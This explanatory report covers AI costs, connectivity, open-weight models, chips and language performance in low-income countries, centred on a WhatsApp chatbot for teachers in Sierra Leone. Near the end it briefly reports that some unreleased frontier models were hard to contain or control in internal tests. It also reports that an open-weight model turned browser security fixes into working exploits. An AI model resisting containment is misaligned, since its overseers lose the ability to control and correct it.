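Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, applied this formula to a chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone, a low-income country. They used the 2024 prices of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for which OpenAI charged 15 cents per million tokens read and 60 cents per million written. The average answer was 156 words long, or roughly 200 tokens, so writing it cost about 0.012 cents. The text took up only 0.8 kilobytes. At $1.01 per gigabyte of mobile data, sending a thousand such answers cost less than a tenth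 of a cent. (This leaves out whatever the messaging app adds to deliver the text, but even ten times as much data would hardly change the total.)

The total cost was 30 cents per thousand answers. More than half of that must have gone on tokens the model read. Teachers' questions were mostly short, but with each one the software sent the model the same instructions twice, on how to help a teacher with few classroom resources. An organisation running such a service could save more by shortening its instructions than by making the answers use less data.

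### How fast the price is falling

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an Epoch AI article, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five standard tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

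The price in that example fell about 700-fold in 18 months, compared with 47-fold at the average rate. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, perhaps because its developer can charge extra until competitors catch up. Two years later, the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year.

Other methods show slower price declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates a five- to tenfold fall each year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked list prices across the whole market, not just the cheapest models, and adjusted them for capability. By that measure, prices per token fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and not at all in the last six months. The price of any one model fell by only about 7% a year.

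A school system that needs simple answers can choose the cheapest model that is good enough, so Roodman and Bye's figure is closer to what it would experience. But it saves very little unless it keeps changing models, and it has to test each new one on local questions before trusting it.

A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a cheaper answer. Many newer models write long chains of reasoning before they reply, and customers pay for those tokens too. Roodman and Bye allow for this by measuring the cost per question. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task and could not establish that it had fallen, although the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026. Investors may also be paying for part of the fall in prices. Nils Lehr, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies are making large losses, so some may be selling answers for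 less than they cost to produce.

### A chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone

In 2020, 34% of Sierra Leone's secondary schools had electricity and 8% had internet access, while among primary schools the figures were 6% and 1%. But 86% of schools were within range of a mobile signal, though often only for calls and texts, and 91% of the teachers whom Björkegren and colleagues surveyed used WhatsApp every day. The chatbot, theTeacher.AI, therefore appeared as a contact in WhatsApp. It passed each question to an OpenAI model and sent back the reply. It answered only questions about education, partly to save money.

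The study followed 469 teachers and head teachers, who sent 40,350 queries over 17 months. At the 2024 price, answering all of them would have cost about $12. Teachers asked for a fact or an explanation in 69% of queries, and 11% were about lesson plans and tests. In a month, the median teacher used the chatbot on about one day and asked three questions, while the busiest tenth asked 21 or more. In one survey, 40% of teachers said they had lent their phones to colleagues who wanted to use the chatbot.

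The share of teachers who were active fell from 70% in the first month after their training to about 25% by the 17th month. These figures slightly overstate use, because the study left out 60 of the 529 otherwise eligible people who never came back after the training day. Still, an average of 53% of teachers used the chatbot at least once a month over the study, while only 25% of surveyed teachers said they used web search for teaching that often.

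To compare costs, the researchers entered a sample of the teachers' questions into the Sierra Leonean version of Google, using a browser that imitated a phone common in the region. Loading one result used an average of 2,499 kilobytes, about 3,100 times as much as an AI answer, because web pages carry images, advertisements and code. At local data prices, loading a thousand pages cost $2.41. AI was 87% cheaper, even including the cost of computing.

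The gap could be wider, because the $2.41 leaves out the page that lists the search results, and people often open more than one result. But the teachers in the study mostly got their answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model that cost more than 30 cents per thousand answers. In 2023, a thousand answers cost $2.38, almost the same as a thousand web pages. In early 2022, they would have cost $30.70.

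When a teacher opens a web page, the teacher pays for the data and advertisers pay for Google's computers. With the chatbot, the teacher pays almost nothing and the project pays OpenAI. A government that wanted to offer such a service to every teacher would have to keep paying for the model, which would cost little, and for training people, which would cost much more.

To assess the quality of the answers, Björkegren and colleagues recruited 25 teachers from around the world and showed each of them ten questions, with one response to each, without saying whether the response was an AI answer or the text of a web page. On a five-point scale, the teachers rated the AI answers higher than the web pages, by 1.23 points for relevance and 1.12 for helpfulness. They thought 10% of the AI answers contained inaccurate information, compared with 31% of the web pages.

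The test put the web at somewhat of a disadvantage. Raters saw the bare text of one page picked at random from the top five results, which could be thousands of words long, whereas someone searching would normally skim several results and choose one. For 74% of the questions, at least one of the top five pages contained most of what was in the AI answer, so a person with enough time and data could usually find the information. The raters were also not Sierra Leonean, so they could hardly judge whether an answer suited a school in Sierra Leone. The researchers found at least three false statements among the 100 AI answers, including a claim that the Dead Sea is the saltiest body of water on Earth.

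It is less certain how far the result applies to other people. The chatbot worked in English, which nearly all the surveyed teachers spoke at home. They had between one and several hours of training, and during pilots some teachers had struggled to write questions that the chatbot could answer usefully. Teachers can usually tell when an answer about their own subject looks wrong, but a farmer asking about an unfamiliar disease might not. The model was old, so a current one would presumably do better. The study did not measure whether pupils learned more, but later trials of AI in poorer countries address that question.

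### Three cents and $2,400

Sierra Leone's output per person was $509 in 2021, or about $1.39 a day. A hundred of these answers would cost 3 cents, about 2% of one day's output, and few useful services cost so little.

OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 of AI each day, nearly five times what the average Sierra Leonean produces in a year and enough to pay for eight million of the chatbot's answers. The figure had been just over $600 in mid-August (Fortune, 2026). *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) describes the same rapid growth.

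The two figures differ so much because they cover different uses. A small model can answer a teacher's question in a few hundred words. An AI agent that writes and tests software uses a much more expensive model and may read and write millions of tokens on one task, and a researcher can keep many agents busy at once. As a given ability gets cheaper, people at the frontier buy more of it and move on to harder work, so their bills rise even as the price of a simple answer falls.

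*LLMersion* (2026), a paper about a language tutor that runs on the learner's own device, gives the standard price of a paid chatbot as $20 a month. That is modest compared with online human tutors, who charge $4 to $40 an hour, but it equals nearly half of Sierra Leone's economic output per person. The table compares these costs and adds a basic smartphone at an assumed price of $40.

| Item | Cost | Share of Sierra Leone's yearly output per person |
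|---|---|---|
| 100 chatbot answers | $0.03 | 0.006% |
| One gigabyte of mobile data | $1.01 | 0.2% |
| Basic smartphone (assumed price) | $40 | 8% |
| Paid chatbot for a year | $240 | 47% |
| One day's AI for the median OpenAI researcher | $2,400 | 472% |

A software developer in Freetown can therefore afford to ask a small model almost anything, but can't work the way developers at OpenAI do. If clients come to expect as much work as agents make possible, the developer won't be able to compete with cheap answers alone.

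The table also shows that the price of AI matters little to somebody who doesn't yet have a phone. The $40 handset costs as much as 130,000 answers, enough for 36 years at ten questions a day.

### Covered but not connected

Lack of coverage explains only a small part of why people are offline. In sub-Saharan Africa, 85% of the population lives within reach of mobile internet but only 37% uses the internet, according to figures from 2023 and 2024 that Björkegren and colleagues cite. Roughly 48% of people have coverage but don't use it, about three times the 15% or so who have no coverage.

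In low-income countries, 27% of people use the internet, compared with 54% in lower-middle-income countries and 93% in high-income ones, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*. Fewer than 5% of people in low-income countries have basic digital skills. So some of those who are online presumably manage with a few familiar apps, as the Sierra Leonean teachers did with WhatsApp.

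Phones are expensive relative to income. *LLMersion* cites an estimate from GSMA, the mobile industry's association, that the cheapest phone with internet access cost 18% of average monthly income across low- and middle-income countries in 2024, and 51% for the poorest fifth of people. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (2026) cites a later GSMA figure of up to 48% for the poorest fifth. The share is probably higher in low-income countries alone, because incomes there are lower and phones cost much the same everywhere. The World Bank found in 2026 that many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone, and that in low-income countries relatively few people own even a basic phone.

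Counting phones can also exaggerate how many people have the use of one. *Structural Silence* (2026), a paper on learners in lower-middle-income Bangladesh, points out that everyone in a household with one smartphone may count as connected. But a daughter who gets the phone for ten minutes in the evening can look up an answer but can't work through a course.

The price of data is another barrier. In a 2022 survey of five African countries, of which only Ethiopia and Uganda are low-income, 77% of internet users said something limited their use. Of those, 66% mentioned the cost of data, while 11% named the quality or availability of the network as the main problem. These answers came from people already online, so they are better evidence of why people use the internet sparingly than of why others don't use it at all. Governments sometimes make data more expensive by taxing it. Bangladesh raised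 one of its taxes on mobile data from 3% in 2016 to 23% in 2024. A fixed broadband line, which a school or clinic might want, costs about a third of average monthly income in low-income countries.

The World Bank estimates that only about half the people in low-income countries have electricity at home. Someone without it can still own a phone, but may have to walk to a shop and pay to charge it.

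### Messages and phone calls

Messaging apps can work over a weak connection because they send little besides the text and can hold a message until the signal returns. Some African phone companies also sell cheap data that works only on social media, or include basic WhatsApp and Facebook free with a bundle. In Sierra Leone, 65% of the surveyed teachers said they chose the chatbot over web search partly because it worked better with their internet access.

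Chatbot users lose some of what the web offers. The chatbot sent long answers in pieces, and the teacher had to reply "Continue" to get the next piece. A short text answer has no diagrams, and the reader sees a single, confidently worded reply instead of several sources to compare. Users also need to be able to read and, in most cases, need a smartphone.

Ordinary text messages work on any phone, but they cost far more than the AI does. An 800-character answer would take about six messages. Even at one cent per message, sending it would cost 200 times as much as producing it. A text-message service therefore has to give very short answers or find somebody to pay the phone company.

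People who can't read can use AI by phone. The caller speaks, one model turns the speech into text, a second writes an answer and a third reads it aloud. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes several services that give farming advice this way. The most common arrangement was a phone line for farmers with basic phones, and WhatsApp or an app for those with smartphones.

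*FormBharo* (2026) describes a voice agent in rural Maharashtra in India, a lower-middle-income country. A mother calls a number and enrols in a health programme for pregnant women and new mothers by talking in Hindi, with nothing to read, type or install. More than half of the women in the poorest fifth of Indian households can't read at all, so they can't use a text-only chatbot.

Users of earlier automated phone lines preferred pressing keys to speaking because the speech recognition was so poor. Recognition has improved a great deal since then, but less for many African languages than for English. Mistakes also accumulate across the three stages. If each stage handled 95% of calls correctly, and their errors were unrelated, only about 86% of calls would be free of mistakes. If even one word is wrong early on, the model may give a fluent answer to a question the farmer didn't ask.

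A call also takes time and costs money. Reading out 156 words takes about a minute, and the caller can't look at the answer again the next day or show it to a neighbour. If airtime cost two cents a minute, a three-minute call would cost as much as 200 text answers from the chatbot. If the number is free to call, the charity or ministry running the service pays instead.

### Models that run without a connection

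A small enough model can run directly on a phone. It then works without a network connection, the user's questions stay on the device and there is no charge per answer. *Multilinguality at the Edge* argues for such models partly because the places with the most languages often have the worst connections. Of the 21 countries with more than 100 living languages, 12 are low-income or lower-middle-income. The World Bank favours small AI for similar reasons.

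Running a model on a cheap phone is difficult because the phone has little memory. A model with two billion parameters takes up about one gigabyte if its developer compresses each parameter to four bits. That might just fit alongside the other software on a phone with two or three gigabytes of memory. A model of that size contains much less information than one running in a data centre and makes more mistakes, particularly on unusual questions. It also lacks new medical advice and crop prices until someone updates it, and its developers can't easily tell when it gives bad answers.

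Running a model offline doesn't save much money for people who have even a weak connection. In Sierra Leone, downloading one gigabyte would cost about a dollar, which is nearly three-quarters of what the average person produces in a day. That is as much as 3,000 answers from the online chatbot would cost. Copying the model from a memory card avoids the download cost, but a phone that can run it well will still cost more than one that only sends messages. Offline models make the most sense where there is no signal at all or where the questions are too private to send abroad. They also suit jobs that don't require broad knowledge, such as recognising a leaf disease from a photograph. One laptop in a school or clinic could also run a better model and share it with nearby phones over local Wi-Fi, though people would have to go there to use it.

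Solar power can supply the 10 to 20 watt-hours a phone needs for a full charge. In five hours of good sun, a lantern with a three-watt panel collects about 15 watt-hours, so charging a phone may leave nothing for the light. A home system with a 20-watt panel collects about 100, enough for the lights and a few phones. Both collect less in the rainy season.

Running a model offline drains a phone's battery faster than using one online. A phone generating answers continuously might draw five watts, which would empty a 15-watt-hour battery in three hours. Online models use less of the phone's power, but they also need a working mast. If the mast is down because the grid has failed or diesel hasn't arrived, a family's solar panel can charge the phone but can't restore the signal.

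## Do open-weight models end dependence on foreign companies?

Open-weight models free a country from depending on any single AI company, because nobody can take back a model it has already downloaded. But the country still needs foreign chips to run a large model, and it will get a better model only if a company abroad, most likely a Chinese one, chooses to publish it.

### What users can do with the weights

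A hospital that has a model's weights can run the model on its own machine instead of through an API, so patients' records never leave the building. It can also keep the same version for as long as it likes. That matters if the hospital has spent months testing the model, since a company can change a model on its API or retire it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

The hospital can also fine-tune the model on its own material. Some companies let API customers do this too, but the altered model stays on the company's computers.

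The weights don't show how a developer made the model. The World Bank distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, such as Switzerland's Apertus, whose developers also publish the training data and code. A user who has only the weights can test a model for bias but can't inspect its training data.

### How a Ugandan team fine-tuned Qwen

Uganda, a low-income country, has about 40 languages. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, adapted Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 to most of them. Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025), in *Sunflower*, describe how:

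1. They collected text. Besides using web pages and existing translations, they scanned out-of-print books and transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station. After cutting duplicates they had about 750 million characters.
2. They continued Qwen's original training on this text, adjusting the weights so that the model got better at predicting the next token. For the larger version, with 32 billion parameters, this took about eight hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips.
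3. They trained it on about 3,000 examples of requests with good answers, mostly translations. To save memory, they left the existing weights alone and trained a small set of extra ones.
4. They corrected its faults. The model sometimes repeated a word endlessly or made up facts, so they gave it pairs of answers and adjusted it to make the better answer more likely. In one pair, the good answer gave the title of Buganda's king as Kabaka and the bad one gave it as Mwami.

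The second step used 64 chip-hours. An H200 costs more to rent than an H100, but even at twice the African price of an H100, that run would have cost less than $2,000. Earlier trial runs would have added to that cost, and collecting the text and paying translators presumably cost far more. An American foundation and a Canadian government agency funded the project.

Sunflower, a cheaply fine-tuned version of Qwen, averaged 0.40 across 31 Ugandan languages on a 0-to-1 scale that measures how closely a translation matches a human one. The original Qwen averaged 0.19. Sunflower also beat GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other large models in 24 of the 31 languages. On a test of general knowledge in three African languages, fine-tuning raised the score from 28% to 42%, still well below GPT-4o's 65%.

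### How big a computer does a model need?

To run at a reasonable speed, a model has to fit in a computer's memory. The space its weights take up is

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, but users can compress it to four with a small loss of accuracy. A model with 8 billion parameters then takes up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding this model takes at least seven of them. In practice it takes a server with eight, because the model also needs memory for the text it is processing. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $240,000.

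Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion for each token. That makes it faster to run, although the server still has to hold all 1.1 trillion in memory.

Smaller models are improving quickly, though. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on a consumer gaming graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

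### When does it pay to run your own?

Suppose a health ministry wants a trillion-parameter model to answer questions, and the model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500 for each answer. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the API price of Moonshot's best open-weight model as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, so each answer would cost 0.7 cents.

The ministry could instead rent a server with eight H100s, paying the same daily price however much it uses the server. At $7.32 per chip-hour, the average world price that Sarah Rees reported, the server costs $1,405 a day. At the $2 that large customers pay, it costs $384 a day.

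| Questions a day | Cost per answer by API | On a server at $7.32 per chip-hour | On a server at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 cents | 141 cents | 38 cents |
| 20,000 | 0.7 cents | 7 cents | 1.9 cents |
| 200,000 | 0.7 cents | 0.7 cents | 0.2 cents |

At the average price, the ministry would need about 200,000 questions a day to break even. The server would have to write almost 1,200 tokens a second around the clock to answer them. Real users mostly ask questions during the day, so the ministry would need extra servers for the busy hours and would pay for them to stand idle at night. (Kimi may also need more than one such server, which would raise the cost further.)

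The teachers in the Sierra Leone study sent about 40,000 queries in 17 months. A server that could answer 200,000 a day would have answered them all in about five hours. Renting it for the full 17 months at the average price would have cost more than $700,000, while the API would have cost about $280 at Kimi's price. An API company avoids most of this waste because it keeps its chips busy with queries from customers all over the world.

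Running a small model on a laptop is much cheaper than renting a server. But a $1,000 laptop that lasts four years still costs about 70 cents a day, enough to pay for more than 2,000 answers from the Sierra Leonean chatbot.

Users can also access an open-weight model through a hosting company. Anyone with enough chips can offer such a model to customers, subject to its licence, and Epoch AI tested some Chinese models through the American hosts Fireworks and Together. A customer who has a dispute with one host can use the same model through another. This gives a small user most of the independence of open weights without having to run a server that may sit idle, but the user's questions still go to someone else's computer.

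Open-weight models can save heavy users a lot of money. In Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, Sentai Simons fine-tuned a Chinese model on about a million legal files to build JibuDocs, which makes paper legal records searchable. He told Xinhua that it cost about $25,000, and that using a commercial service such as Anthropic's Claude would have cost over $1 million (*Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions*, 2026).

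Xinhua is China's state news agency. The second figure is Simons's own estimate and comes to more than a dollar per file. Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as Kimi, and at its price a dollar pays for reading 250,000 tokens, or roughly 375 pages. The estimate therefore makes sense only if the files were very long, the software had to read them several times, or it wrote a great deal about each. A cheaper closed model would also have narrowed the difference.

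### How far behind are open models?

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using its own index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, up from about three months in its October 2025 estimate.

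The gap looks wider on some tests. *How far behind are open models?* found, across 17 benchmarks, that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions but by eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the secret tests are probably a better guide. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months.

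The gap also changes quickly. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, three points below Claude Opus 5.5. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), though changes to the index may explain part of the increase.

A teacher planning lessons will hardly notice a lag of a few months. The lag matters much more when detecting fraud or defending a bank's computers, because the attackers may have a newer model.

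### Chinese models in Africa

Most of the popular open-weight models are Chinese. Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026) cites a New York Times analysis that found Chinese developers had made 19 of the 25 most-downloaded open models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. By late 2025, Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama as the most-downloaded model family there, according to the Atlantic Council.

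Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek's adoption rate was two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions (Global Advisors, 2026). Microsoft (2026) attributes DeepSeek's popularity there partly to promotion and to partnerships with firms such as Huawei. DeepSeek also offers a free chatbot, which probably accounts for much of this use. Its users send their questions to DeepSeek's computers, so they depend on the company just as ChatGPT's users depend on OpenAI.

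Evidence about developers who use open-weight models is mostly anecdotal. Michael Michie, who runs a Kenyan AI start-up, told Xinhua that most of his clients choose Chinese models, partly because the models need less computing power and Kenya has few AI chips. Curacel, a Nigerian insurance technology company, uses Z.ai's GLM for routine jobs such as extracting data but still uses Western models for complex or sensitive work, according to allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026). Kenya and Nigeria are both lower-middle-income countries. Among low-income countries, Uganda's Sunflower is the best-documented case.

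Sunflower also shows that a model can keep the political bias of the model it was built on. allAfrica reports that it gave answers favourable to Beijing about China's political system and avoided some sensitive questions, so its developers chose a Google model for another project. Semafor found that officials from many governments were wary of Chinese open models for similar reasons, and because the companies that made them had not disclosed their training data. Fine-tuning can change some of these answers, but somebody has to notice them first.

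### Chips and the next model

A country that downloads a model still needs chips to run it, so the dependence shifts, as allAfrica puts it, to the suppliers of hardware and cloud services. The United States has considerable power over that supply. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped the number of advanced AI chips most countries could import. Small orders would have been exempt, so the caps would hardly have affected a university in Malawi, but they showed that Washington could limit other countries' access to chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and now promotes exports of American AI.

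American controls can also affect African developers indirectly, by slowing the Chinese companies whose models they use. Chinese developers had got around limits on importing Nvidia chips by renting them in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have required an American licence (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. With a release every 12 months, Moonshot's newest Kimi model would be three months older on average than it is now, and each model might also be further behind the frontier when it is released.

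Companies may also stop publishing their best models. The World Bank, using figures from Stanford's *AI Index*, reports that the share of notable new models that were open fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025. Its chart shows a rise from 45% to 50% in 2023 and hardly any change between 2024 and 2025, although the Bank calls the decline steady. The figures count all models equally, regardless of quality, so they don't show whether the best open models are getting scarcer.

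Individual companies' decisions are more worrying. Meta, which did much to popularise open weights with Llama, paused work on its largest open model and released Muse Spark as a closed one in April 2026. In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Epoch AI lists 2025's Qwen3-Max as available only by API too, so this was not a complete change of direction. Alibaba has published many smaller models while keeping some of its strongest ones for paying customers. The World Bank says companies tend to give technology away when this earns them more in a related business, such as cloud computing, than it costs them in lost sales. If that stops being true, they have little reason to keep releasing open models.

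Licences matter less for now. Llama's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, but no company in Burundi has that many. Models already released under open licences should stay open, but a company can set stricter terms for its next model.

Sunbird AI would lose relatively little if Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen. It could keep using the version it has and would still own the text it collected. If another company published a better model, the team could repeat the main training run in a day, though it would have to test the result again. Old models go out of date, but a country with good data of its own can switch suppliers fairly cheaply.

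### Who gets the strongest models?

A company that sells access through an API can refuse to serve a whole country, as OpenAI did when it blocked its API in China in July 2024. According to EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world*, DeepSeek's share of the market at the end of 2025 was 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and about 43% in Russia, all places where the big American AI companies don't officially offer their chatbots. Open weights are most valuable to people in such countries, who may have no other legal way to use a good model.

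Companies also limit some models to chosen partners. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, including several of the largest American technology companies. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. A bank in Kampala could not use it to check its own systems, but would benefit if Microsoft used it to fix Windows.

Some of the strongest models may never go on sale. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones that have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said it might slow down or hold back. If companies keep their best models to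 themselves, Raschka's measure will understate how far open models lag behind, because it compares them only with publicly available closed models.

There are good safety reasons for some of these limits. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block the user and fix the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for the copies, and users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. In October 2026, Epoch AI showed that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish these fixes in the browser's code before users receive the update, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim.

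People in low-income countries have reason to worry about such attacks too. Where a gigabyte of data costs most of a day's income, many users will put off updating their phones, which gives attackers longer to exploit the flaws those updates fix.

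## How well does AI work in the languages people speak?

The best AI models now answer written exam questions almost as well in Swahili or Yoruba as in English. Cheaper models do worse. Few tests cover the smaller African languages, and even the best open speech recognition gets about one word in three wrong. Models do badly in a language mainly because there is little text in it for them to learn from. Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, also make many languages more expensive to use. If nobody has written a test for a language, developers may not notice that a model fails in it.

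### Little text to learn from

English accounts for 42.6% of the pages in Common Crawl, a huge web archive that many developers use to train AI models, according to the World Bank. German, with about 130 million speakers, accounts for 5.8%. Hausa has 94 million speakers in Nigeria alone. About 60 million people speak Amharic, mostly in low-income Ethiopia, and perhaps 15 million speak Chichewa, the main language of low-income Malawi. The Bank's chart groups all three under "other languages", and each makes up well under 0.1% of the archive.

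The Bank also reports that 61% of the training datasets on Hugging Face are in English. This figure comes from a chart that covers only ten languages and counts datasets regardless of size, so it is a rough guide. Most companies don't publish what they train on.

A language can have many speakers but little text if people do their official writing in another language. Catalan has only about 10 million speakers, but their schools, newspapers and government write in it, and the Bank counts it as well supplied with data. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on nearly 8,000 times as many tokens as Lelapa AI had in five African languages combined for its model InkubaLM.

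Models can use what they learn in one language when they answer in another, though. If a model has learned from English text how malaria spreads, and from a modest amount of Yoruba how Yoruba words relate to English ones, it can explain malaria in Yoruba. This works less well for things that people have written about only locally, or not at all, such as how farmers in one district store their maize.

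### Why some languages cost more

Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, explain how developers usually build a tokeniser. The software starts with single characters and finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text. It joins them into a new piece, then repeats the process. In the phrase "she shakes shoes", it would join "s" and "h" first. Recent tokenisers can have 200,000 pieces or more.

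Because the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while a Yoruba word may be split into several. Amharic has its own script, and computers store each of its characters as three bytes. If the tokeniser has no piece for a character, that character can take up to three tokens.

Suppose a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in another language. Providers bill by the token, so the sentence costs three times as much in the other language. It also takes a model about three times as long to write and uses three times as much of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) counts about 1.22 tokens per English word, so a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 English words, but would hold the equivalent of only 35,000 in the other language.

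*Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) measured how many tokens each language needs for every token of English, using 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The table gives the ratios.

| Language | GPT-4's tokeniser | GPT-4o's tokeniser | Qwen 2.5's tokeniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.98 | 1.42 | 1.98 |
| Kinyarwanda | 1.84 | 1.47 | 1.84 |
| Somali | 2.45 | 1.82 | 2.44 |
| Hausa | 2.96 | 2.15 | 2.86 |
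| Yoruba | 4.63 | 3.14 | 4.24 |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 | 3.83 |
| Hindi | 5.41 | 1.53 | 5.15 |

In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 models still use GPT-4o's 2024 tokeniser. Serval tested six tokenisers from widely used 2026 models on translated news. Across 124 language varieties, the median needed 1.69 to 2.15 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokeniser.

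Google's Gemma 4 does much better on Amharic than GPT-5. Somide found that Gemma 4 uses 2.47 times as many tokens per word in Amharic as in English, compared with 7.36 times for GPT-5. These ratios exaggerate the gap between the languages, because Amharic uses fewer words than English to say the same thing. Churchill and Skiena compared whole sentences and got a ratio of 5.91 for the tokeniser that GPT-5 uses. Adjusting Gemma 4's ratio in the same way gives about 2.

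Developers can fix much of the problem. Hindi's ratio fell by more than two-thirds between two OpenAI tokenisers, and *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) found nearly the same value as the lower ratio, 1.57, on different sentences. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) tested a way of building tokenisers that treats languages more evenly, and found no measurable loss in overall efficiency. A clinic or ministry can't easily change a model's tokeniser itself, because the model has already learned what each token means.

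Buyers also need to compare the price of a whole document, not just the ratio to English. Serval found that Anthropic's newest tokeniser split an English text into 84,000 tokens, while other tokenisers split it into 52,000 to 54,000.

For short questions, the extra cost hardly matters. The chatbot for Sierra Leone's teachers cost 30 cents per thousand answers in English. Using Câmara's token ratios for GPT-4o, the same thousand answers would cost at most 94 cents in Yoruba and about $2 in Amharic, or a fifth of a cent per answer in Amharic. If the price of a given level of ability keeps falling 13-fold a year, Yoruba speakers will pay roughly what English speakers paid five months earlier.

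The difference in cost between languages matters more for long documents and heavy use. Somide estimates that a customer-service assistant answering a million queries a month on GPT-5 would cost $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. But this assumes that every query and every answer is 1,000 words long, while the teachers' answers averaged 156 words.

AI doesn't necessarily give worse answers in languages that cost more to process. Somide compared token ratios with GPT-4o's test scores in 15 African languages and found no correlation. Wolof, which is cheap to process, had the lowest average score, 37%, while Amharic scored 59%. However, Serval cites an earlier study of 16 African languages that found lower accuracy where tokenisers cut words into more pieces. Wolof's low score, at least, is easier to explain by a shortage of text than by tokenisation.

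### How far has the gap closed?

The clearest evidence comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects, including law, medicine and physics. *Multilingual support* gives scores on translated versions of the exam for Anthropic's current models, and an October 2025 edition gives them for older models. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score.

| Language | Haiku 3.5 (older, small) | Opus 4 (older, large) | Haiku 5.5 (current, small) | Fable 5.2 (current, large) |
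|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 95.3 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 99.6 |
| Hindi | 80.1 | 96.7 | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| Swahili | 64.7 | 89.5 | 94.0 | 99.2 |
| Yoruba | 46.1 | 78.9 | 87.0 | 98.5 |

The gap in Yoruba has shrunk from 21 points to 1.5 for the largest models. The old and new scores aren't strictly comparable, though, because Anthropic switched to a different set of translations and let the new models reason at length before answering.

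A school system in a poor country would probably use a small model, and for small models the gap still matters. If a small model gets 90% of questions right in English, 87% of that score in Yoruba is about 78%, which means more than twice as many mistakes.

The World Bank reports much worse results, with an average gap of about 45 percentage points between English or French and 16 African languages. It also says that ChatGPT recognises only 10 to 20% of sentences in Hausa. That is hard to reconcile with Somide's figures, in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 68% of exam questions in Hausa correctly, compared with about 25% expected from guessing. Neither of the Bank's figures describes the best current models.

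The good news covers few languages, however. Anthropic's table lists only 14 besides English, and only two of them, Swahili and Yoruba, are from sub-Saharan Africa. *IrokoBench* (2024) warned that results in Swahili don't reflect how models perform in Africa's 2,000 or more languages, most of which have far less digital text. Across the three tests that Somide used, GPT-4o averaged 74% in Swahili, 64% in Kinyarwanda, 56% in Luganda and 45% in Lingala. Newer models have probably improved on all of these scores, but companies seldom publish results for each language.

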